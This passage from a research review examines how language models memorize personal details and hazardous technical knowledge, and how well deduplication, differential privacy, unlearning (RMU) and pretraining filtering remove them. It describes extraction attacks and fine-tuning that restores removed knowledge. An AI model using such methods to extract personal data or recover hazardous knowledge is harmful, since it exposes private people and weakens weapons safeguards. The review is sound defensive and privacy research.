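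The clearest recent result on details that occur once comes from fine-tuning. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) fine-tuned two small models on text containing phone numbers, then prompted them with the words before each number. Llama-3.2-1B completed 33.5 percent of the numbers that occurred once in the dataset, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B completed 44.8 percent. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer records should therefore not assume that a record is safe because it appears only once. The risk from a single page in pretraining is probably much lower, because the page is a tiny share of the data and the model can forget it as training continues.

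Commercial chatbots have given out real people's phone numbers. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes a Spanish engineer who received at least eight messages or calls between August and October 2026 from people looking for businesses, including an online pharmacy and a bicycle shop. The sources he could identify were mostly Google's Gemini Flash and, in one case, ChatGPT. Gizmodo (2026) mentions a software developer in Israel who got customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number.

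These cases may not be extraction. Gizmodo calls the training-data explanation an assumption, and a chatbot could also have found the number through a web search or made it up. Even the repeated calls to the engineer don't rule out invention. A model generates some digit sequences more often than others, so if his number looks like a typical Spanish mobile number, the model could keep producing it even if it wasn't in the training data. The source of the number affects which remedy can work, because unlearning can't remove a number that the chatbot looks up.

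### What a failed extraction means

A model may have memorized a detail even if an attack fails to extract it. Nasr and colleagues tested ChatGPT on the 1,000 longest passages it had already produced under the repeated-word attack. Given all but the last 50 tokens of each passage, ChatGPT completed only 3.5 percent exactly. A related model with less training as a chat assistant, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, completed 75 percent. Using only the ordinary completion test would have revealed almost no memorization in the chat model.

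Prompting a model with the original text before an email address or phone number extracts more of these details than prompting it with the owner's name, according to *Private Memorization Editing* (2025). The same was true of Hubble's biographies. Developers should prompt with this text, which they have and outsiders often don't. Results for one kind of detail may not apply to another. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026), which studied email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles, warns against extending its leakage rates to government identifiers or to financial and health information.

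A more sensitive test looks at the probability that the model gives to a detail, whether or not the detail ever appears in its output. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compare the score of a suspected training text *s* with the scores of *N* similar texts that were not in the training data:

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of comparison texts that score at least as high as } s}{N + 1}$$

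For a phone number, the comparison texts could be 999 random numbers with the same area code, each placed after the same words. If none scores as high as the real number, $\hat{p}$ is 1/1,000, which is strong evidence that the model has memorized the real number. If 300 do, $\hat{p}$ is about 0.3 and the test is inconclusive. The model could still output the number when given a different prompt. Cooper and colleagues stress that failing to pass the threshold isn't evidence against memorization.

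The comparison also reveals false positives. OLMo 2 32B completed 7.54 percent of 10-token passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data. Its rate on comparable articles outside the data was about a quarter as high, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were just good predictions. For Llama 3.1 70B, a probability as low as $10^{-21}$ of generating a 50-token passage from a book could indicate memorization, even though nobody could extract such a passage by sampling. A detail can therefore be memorized without being extractable in practice, at least until further training changes the model.

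### Removing duplicates

Developers can reduce memorization before training by removing duplicate text. This should help most with details that spread through copying, such as those on a contact page that appears on many sites. It does nothing for a page with no copies, and it may miss a phone number that appears on 50 otherwise different pages.

The Pythia models show that deduplication can have little benefit. Their developers trained one set on the Pile and another on a deduplicated version. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each model and counted the distinct 50-token strings that matched its training data. The 6.9B model produced 1.28 million without deduplication and 1.31 million with it. They estimated that both versions could produce about 6.8 million in total. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to coarse deduplication, which left many repeated passages inside documents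 that differed overall. Their count covers all kinds of text, so deduplication may have protected copied contact pages better than these totals indicate.

### Differential privacy and repeated details

Differential privacy works on every training sequence, repeated or not. A training procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one sequence and any set *S* of possible outcomes,

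$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

Let *S* be the outcome that the trained model gives a certain phone number when someone asks for it. The inequality limits how much more likely *S* becomes when the training data include the sequence containing that number. A smaller *ε* gives a tighter limit, and *δ* is a small allowance for failure.

To achieve this, developers usually change how the model learns from each batch:

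$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \text{noise of scale } \sigma C\right)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient from sequence *i*, the change in the weights that would make the model predict that sequence better. The method shrinks any gradient longer than *C* to length *C*, sums the gradients, adds random noise and divides by the batch size *B*. Each sequence contributes at most *C*, so the noise can hide its contribution. Ten sequences with the same phone number can contribute up to 10*C* in the same direction, but the amount of noise stays the same.

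With *k* copies, the guarantee's *ε* becomes *kε*, because the inequality applies once for each copy removed. The allowance *δ* grows too. Suppose that *ε* is 2 and that a model trained without a particular seven-digit number would have a 1 in 10 million chance of guessing it. Leaving *δ* aside, the guarantee allows one copy to multiply that chance by up to $e^2$, or about 7.4. With ten copies, the factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, which is too large for the guarantee to limit the chance at all.

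| Copies | *kε* | Largest possible increase | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 times | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 2 | 4 | 55 times | 1 in 180,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 times | 1 in 450 |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million times | 1 in 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million times | No limit |

These are upper limits, and the real chances may be far lower. But the guarantee is strongest for single copies, which ordinary pretraining seems to memorize least. In this example the guarantee ends at nine copies, while Hubble's 8B model could complete invented biographies almost perfectly after training on 16 copies. A phone number on a dozen differently worded pages could therefore get past deduplication and also fall outside the formal guarantee.

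### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of *ε* ≤ 2.0 and *δ* ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sequence may hold several short documents or part of a long one. Ten copies of a phone number within one sequence count as one copy under this guarantee.

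The training mixture can also include the same page several times. Google sampled documents from better sources more often, up to seven times each, but fewer than three times for most sources. The guarantee counts each copy as a separate sequence. In the worst case, a phone number on a single web page would have seven copies, and the limit in the example above would rise from 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 8.

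In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that VaultGemma essentially hasn't learned a fact if information about it occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally provide the fact if many sequences contain it. That is the right behaviour for the capital of France, but the method treats a widely copied home address the same way.

To measure memorization in VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, Google gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training data samples. It never produced the next 50 tokens, even when the test allowed a 10 percent difference. All the earlier Gemma models trained without differential privacy had detectable memorization. But a random sample of training text contains few heavily repeated passages, so the test provides little evidence about those.

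In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested models on 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.7 percent for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9 percent for the larger Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8 percent.

Some of these completions may not be memorization, since the test included no comparable passages from outside the training data. In Carlini and colleagues' earlier study of repeated text, good prediction alone was enough to complete about 6 percent of the passages. But VaultGemma also completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a long, unguessable string of random-looking characters, so it evidently memorized some repeated text, which the guarantee permits.

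Diwan and colleagues also report that 2 of 200 simple prompts, such as "Email address of {name} is", produced details of real people. They say this isn't proof of memorization. The prompts combined six templates with ten common first names, and the model always gave its most probable continuation, so the 200 prompts could produce at most 60 different outputs. In the example they show, the email address exists, but they confirmed only the country code of the phone number. A model can get an address right by combining a common name with an employer's usual format.

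Differential privacy can make a model less accurate. VaultGemma, which was trained with it, scored 11 percent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 40 percent for Gemma 3 1B. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of facts in the models' text that were correct, which on science topics averaged 39.5 percent for VaultGemma and 50.4 percent for Gemma 3 1B. The two models differ in more than privacy, and neither test sorts its questions by how common the facts are, so the results don't show whether the losses from privacy fall mainly on rare facts, as Feldman's theory suggests they should.

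### Removing one person's data can expose another's

Erasing someone's data can put other people's data at risk. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) found that removing the training examples most vulnerable to a privacy attack made previously safe examples vulnerable to the same attack. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, explains that a model may memorize the remaining records more to make up for the lost information.

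The original experiments used image classifiers. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found the same effect in language models. They inserted real email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on that text. They collected the model's most probable continuations of 25,000 short prompts and noted every address from the training data that appeared. They then deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the prompts.

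When Borkar and colleagues deleted addresses from the training data and retrained the model, their prompts produced new addresses. It took four rounds before the prompts produced none. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Chance differences between training runs could have caused some of this, so they also retrained five models without deleting anything. The models trained after deletions revealed more new addresses than these did every time.

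The newly exposed addresses had been close to extraction from the start, since they were already easier for the first model to predict than addresses that never appeared. Part of the effect may arise because each prompt has only one most probable continuation, so when the top address is deleted, the next one can take its place. In that case, the deletion changes which address an attacker sees more than it changes how much the model has stored, but the person whose address is now visible still loses privacy.

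Adding people's data can also expose others. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on growing sets of addresses and sampled from each. The model trained on half of the addresses revealed 57 of them, and the one trained on all of them revealed 283. Much of the increase came from the added addresses, but those already in the smaller sets also became easier to extract, in one case by a factor of more than seven. More personal data can therefore raise the overall risk, which is compatible with the onion effect, where removing some people's data shifts the risk among those who remain.

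In another experiment, some addresses that couldn't be extracted soon after the model saw them became extractable after it trained on text with similar names. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorization. They found 177 cases, and when they retrained the models without the overlapping text, all but 10 of the addresses remained unextractable. Ordinary forgetting therefore doesn't reliably protect details seen early in training, because later text about someone else can make them extractable.

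Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned mostly small models in these experiments and removed data exactly, by retraining without it. They didn't test approximate unlearning methods such as NPO. It is also unclear how large the effect would be in pretraining, where one person's details are a far smaller share of the data.

### Handling an erasure request

A developer who receives an erasure request should first find out where the chatbot gets the personal detail. If a phone number comes from a web search, the developer has to block it there. If the model seems to have memorized the number, the developer can search the training data for every copy, including versions in other formats, such as a Spanish number with "+34" in front. Deleting one page and retraining would achieve little if 20 other pages list the same number.

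How many times the number was repeated also affects which protection is enough. If a model has a guarantee like VaultGemma's and the number was in only one training sequence, there should be almost nothing to unlearn. If there were ten copies, the guarantee doesn't help, and the developer has to test the model using the original text around the number and compare the number's probability with those of random numbers. Searching the outputs for the person's name isn't enough, since models can reveal facts about little-known people without naming them.

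Because of the onion effect, the test should also cover other people. Those most likely to be affected are people whose details were already almost extractable, and people with similar names or addresses in the same format. A developer could measure how easily their details can be extracted before and after the removal, and again after any later fine-tuning. Handling requests in batches would take less work, but each batch could expose people who never made a request and don't know that their data are in the model.

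## Hazardous technical knowledge

Developers also want to stop models from helping people build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The knowledge involved includes at least three kinds of material, which differ in how often they appear in training data. Textbook facts, such as how viruses reproduce, appear in a huge number of documents. Specialist details, such as the result of one experiment, may appear in only a few papers. Practical know-how, such as working out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing, is seldom written down, and people mostly learn it from one another.

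### How much of it is in training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide a rough measure for biology. They searched 410 million web documents for "proxy" knowledge, related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. A keyword filter flagged 8.42 percent of the documents, or about 35 million. Adding a classifier at its most selective setting reduced this to 0.94 percent, or about 4 million.

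The filters also flagged harmless text, including a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, so neither figure is the true share. In a test on labelled documents, 44 percent of the documents the keyword filter flagged were relevant. But more than a third of all the documents in that test were relevant, so the result doesn't carry over to ordinary web text. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure the filters' accuracy on the real corpus.

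The figures also count documents on a topic rather than mentions of a fact. A corpus can contain millions of documents about viruses but only one that reports a given result. *Deep Ignorance* gives no comparable share for chemistry or cybersecurity, or for practical know-how, which would be hard to count because it has no fixed wording. Several leading developers had said by then that they filter hazardous text, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had disclosed how much they removed.

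### What WMDP's questions test

The usual test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 about biology, 1,987 about cybersecurity and 408 about chemistry. Experts wrote questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, and left out any they considered too sensitive to publish.

The questions cover all three kinds of knowledge, but the proportions are unclear. They certainly include textbook facts, since 271 of the cybersecurity questions test background knowledge and 127 of the chemistry questions test general knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) classified 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions as not about dangerous knowledge, and found that these tended to be more basic.

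Many of the biology questions are more specialized, because the experts based them on research papers. But *The WMDP Benchmark* says that a low-skilled person could find most of the material in two of its six biology categories through routine online sources. The biology questions also cover some practical know-how, such as troubleshooting experiments, though a written question can only test know-how that someone has put into words.

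Repetition counts hardly apply to the roughly 880 cybersecurity questions that ask the model to interpret code or network data, which takes skill more than memory.

Nobody seems to have sorted WMDP's results by how often the facts appear in training data. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports results by field, as do newer papers such as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), whose method lowered accuracy in both biology and cybersecurity further than RMU did. *SHRED* (2026) compared the correct answers with the texts that WMDP supplies for unlearning and found a shared keyword for 92.9 percent of the biology answers and 46.1 percent of the cybersecurity answers, but many matches were coincidental. It concludes that many questions depend on knowledge outside those texts.

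Sorting the biology questions by frequency should be feasible, because O'Brien and colleagues trained their models mostly on DCLM, a public corpus in which someone could look up a co-occurrence count for each question. Comparing the filtered and unfiltered models at each count would show whether filtering works better on rare facts.

Unlike TOFU, WMDP tests knowledge that overlaps substantially with ordinary pretraining data, so researchers don't have to teach it to a model before trying to remove it (*ICCU*, 2026). However, a high score can partly reflect guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the 1,273 biology questions right. Three models all answered 405 of the 1,273 correctly when shown only the answer options.

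### What RMU removed

*The WMDP Benchmark* tested RMU, which disrupts a model's internal representations of hazardous text. The forget set was biology papers and GitHub passages about hacking, and the retain set was Wikipedia text. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after unlearning. Random guessing would score 25 percent.

| Test | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
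| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell close to chance, and the overall MMLU score barely changed. But two of the models also fell to about chance on introductory virology, which nobody meant to remove. RMU seems to suppress whole topics, including well-known facts as well as specialist ones. The retain set may be part of the cause, because general Wikipedia text does little to indicate which virology to keep.

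The effect also extended to questions outside the benchmark. The developers had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and Zephyr's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions both before and after RMU. This is encouraging if the goal is to suppress a field, but it doesn't show that the facts are gone, since retraining restored most of the specialized WMDP knowledge in the tests described earlier.

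### Deep Ignorance

Filtering is meant to prevent a model from learning the facts in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and a final stage of 50 billion included more scientific papers and worked questions.

The keyword filter used 6,178 technical terms, selected from those a language model had extracted from about 15,000 papers on hazardous topics. It flagged any document that contained at least two of them. The stronger version of the method removed every flagged document, or 8.42 percent of documents in the first stage and 9.36 percent in the final one. A weaker version passed flagged documents in the final stage to a classifier, which removed 4.96 percent. Filtering increased computation by less than 1 percent, even when the classifier was used in both stages.

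They dropped the 405 biology questions that models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder test that hides the options from the model and checks which one it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25 percent on both tests. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of language and common sense.

| Filter in first stage | Filter in final stage | Hazardous, options shown | Hazardous, options hidden | MMLU | Ordinary tests, average |
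|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

The filtered models did about as well as chance when the answer options were hidden. When given the options, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, perhaps because the options helped them guess. Filtering had little effect on scores on the ordinary tests.

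The unfiltered model had learned little specialist knowledge. It scored only 11 points above chance on the harder test, compared with 21 points for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had far more training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that filtering can keep a modest amount of specialist knowledge out of a small model, but weaker evidence that it would work on models that learn more from each document.

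O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on papers about hazardous topics, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge, as one would expect if the facts were missing and not just hidden.

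O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't very many, and that someone able to run 100 could probably run more. They suggest finding suitable text may be harder. If so, filtering gives more lasting protection against specialist details than against textbook facts, which anyone could restore using a textbook.

Filtering did not protect against information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. However, no combination of the two methods withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and text supplied in the prompt.

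This limitation is serious for models that can search the web, but less so for details that the search can't find. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that people who can search for information themselves may gain little from a model that repeats it. The limitation could even be useful for models that a company hosts, because the company could give only trusted users access to a database of the filtered material.

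### Other filtering results

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on general knowledge, code or prose. They describe the drop as 33 percent because they count only the points above chance, which fell from 8.7 to 5.8. They don't report the share of documents removed.

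Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents weakened the model much less, to the level of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

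Medicine is a large subject full of widely repeated facts, so this experiment shows that filtering can also work on common knowledge, provided the developer is willing to give up the model's knowledge of the whole field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

Not every developer filters for specific hazards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection of individual harms to future training runs.

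### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filters miss some documents, and a model learns from whatever they miss. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, therefore let the model learn the unwanted material but try to confine it to weights that they can later delete. Their method, selective gradient masking, sets aside a small part of each layer and treats text in three ways:

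- Text labelled as unwanted changes only the weights set aside.
- Text labelled as safe trains the model with those weights switched off.
- Text without a confident label trains the whole model.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

In one experiment, researchers compared two ways of removing Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When they deliberately left some Spanish text unlabelled, filtering quickly became less effective, because the model learned Spanish from even a few missed stories. Selective gradient masking lost its effect more slowly, because the unlabelled text mostly changed weights already specialized in Spanish, and deleting those weights removed much of what the model had learned from it.

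They also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, then measured how much biology text it took to restore normal performance. It took 92 million tokens after selective gradient masking, 13 million after RMU, and 85 or 92 million after filtering, depending on how strict the filter was. However, the model needed about 6 percent more computing power to learn everything else equally well.

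Spanish and Wikipedia biology are broad subjects that recur constantly in the training data, so neither experiment tests a rare fact. If one paper with a specialist detail goes unlabelled, the model might still store the detail in the removable weights because the paper's vocabulary is familiar. The detail might also end up in other weights, and a test of average performance on biology wouldn't show that.

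*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that removable weights can give a developer two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the approach to behaviours learned through reinforcement learning rather than to knowledge.

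*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) leaves hazardous knowledge in the model and trains the model to refuse to share it unless the answer begins with a special marker. The company's software adds the marker, and the model still refuses if a user pastes the marker into a prompt. Because nothing is deleted, anyone who bypasses this restriction gains access to the hazardous knowledge.

### Do filters catch rare facts more reliably?

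Filtering should work best on rare facts, at least in a simple model. Suppose a filter catches each relevant document with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It then catches all *k* documents containing a fact with probability $0.95^k$, and misses $0.05k$ of them on average.

| Documents containing the fact | Chance that none remain | Expected number left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
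| 3 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 50 |

A filter that catches 95 percent of the documents containing a hazardous fact will probably remove the fact entirely if it appears in only three papers. If the fact appears in 1,000 documents, about 50 will remain, which may be enough for a model to learn it well. The filter would have to catch 99.9 percent to leave an average of one document out of 1,000.

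The assumption that every document is equally easy to catch is weak. Suppose 90 percent of relevant documents are standard papers and the other 10 percent are unusual documents, and the filter catches 99 percent of the standard papers but only 59 percent of the unusual documents. It still catches 95 percent overall. But if a fact appears only in three unusual documents, the chance that the filter removes all three is $0.59^3$, or about 0.21. On average, 41 percent of the documents containing that fact would remain, compared with 5 percent for a typical common fact.

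There are good reasons to expect such uneven errors. The keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of relevant documents in tests, but most of the test documents were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them. O'Brien and colleagues warn that classifiers trained on such material may do worse on other text, such as lecture transcripts or news articles. They added rewritten papers to the training data to reduce this problem, but still trained the classifier only on English.

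Chen and colleagues saw a similar problem at Anthropic. The classifier that scored best on artificial test documents didn't help when they added it as a second step in filtering real training data, and accuracy on the hazardous questions rose slightly. They suspect the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

A fact's rarity may therefore matter less than how people write about it. Specialist papers are easy to flag because they are full of distinctive terms. *Position* (2026), which warns that censors could misuse alignment methods, notes that keyword filters remove specific facts more easily than abstract ideas. Practical advice in everyday language could pass through a keyword filter even if it appears only once, and so could a detail mentioned briefly in a document about something else. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, which picked up some French from short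 phrases in English documents.

If the objection is right, the filter's advantage could reverse when measured by the share of text removed, but not necessarily when measured by what the model learns. One surviving document usually teaches a model little, as Hubble's single-copy texts showed, while 50 may teach it a lot. But a single document teaches more when the model is large or sees it late in training. Developers can also make a filter more sensitive, though it will then remove more harmless text.

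### Combining common facts

Another objection is that dangerous capability may come mainly from combining common facts. A model that understands basic biology and can plan, solve problems and search for information might not need many rare details. In that case, removing those details would lower its score on specialist questions without making it much less dangerous.

WMDP can't settle this. *The WMDP Benchmark* acknowledges that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of an attack. It also argues that an attack requires several components, so removing knowledge of some of them reduces the risk. Both points are reasonable, but the second holds only if the model can't replace the missing component.

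Suppose a task has ten steps. A model has a 90 percent chance of completing each of the nine steps that use common facts, and an 80 percent chance of completing the tenth, which depends on a rare detail. If the steps are independent, it completes the whole task 31 percent of the time. If removing the detail lowers the chance for that step to 5 percent, it completes the task only 2 percent of the time. But the removal may achieve almost nothing if the model can look the detail up, work it out or complete the task another way. This approach also doesn't apply to a task whose steps all rely on common facts.

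Removing rare knowledge is therefore most useful when a task requires a detail that is hard to find or rediscover. The open-book results show that filtered models can use a missing fact once someone supplies it, but not how often a model could find or derive the fact unaided. A model with 6.9 billion parameters is also a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

Removing common facts would address this objection more directly, but it would do much more harm to legitimate uses. RMU damaged knowledge of introductory virology, which suggests what students, doctors and vaccine researchers might lose. *The WMDP Benchmark* didn't attempt unlearning for chemistry for a similar reason, because it was unclear whether the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of useful knowledge.

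Experimenters could study the question in a harmless field, such as repairing obsolete machines. They would train one model on unfiltered data, one without facts that appear in only a few documents, and one without widely repeated facts, then give all three the same multi-step repair tasks, with and without web search. Each model would need enough attempts that a failure didn't just reflect weak elicitation. If the model without rare facts did almost as well as the unfiltered one, that would support the view that common facts and the ability to combine them matter more than rare facts.
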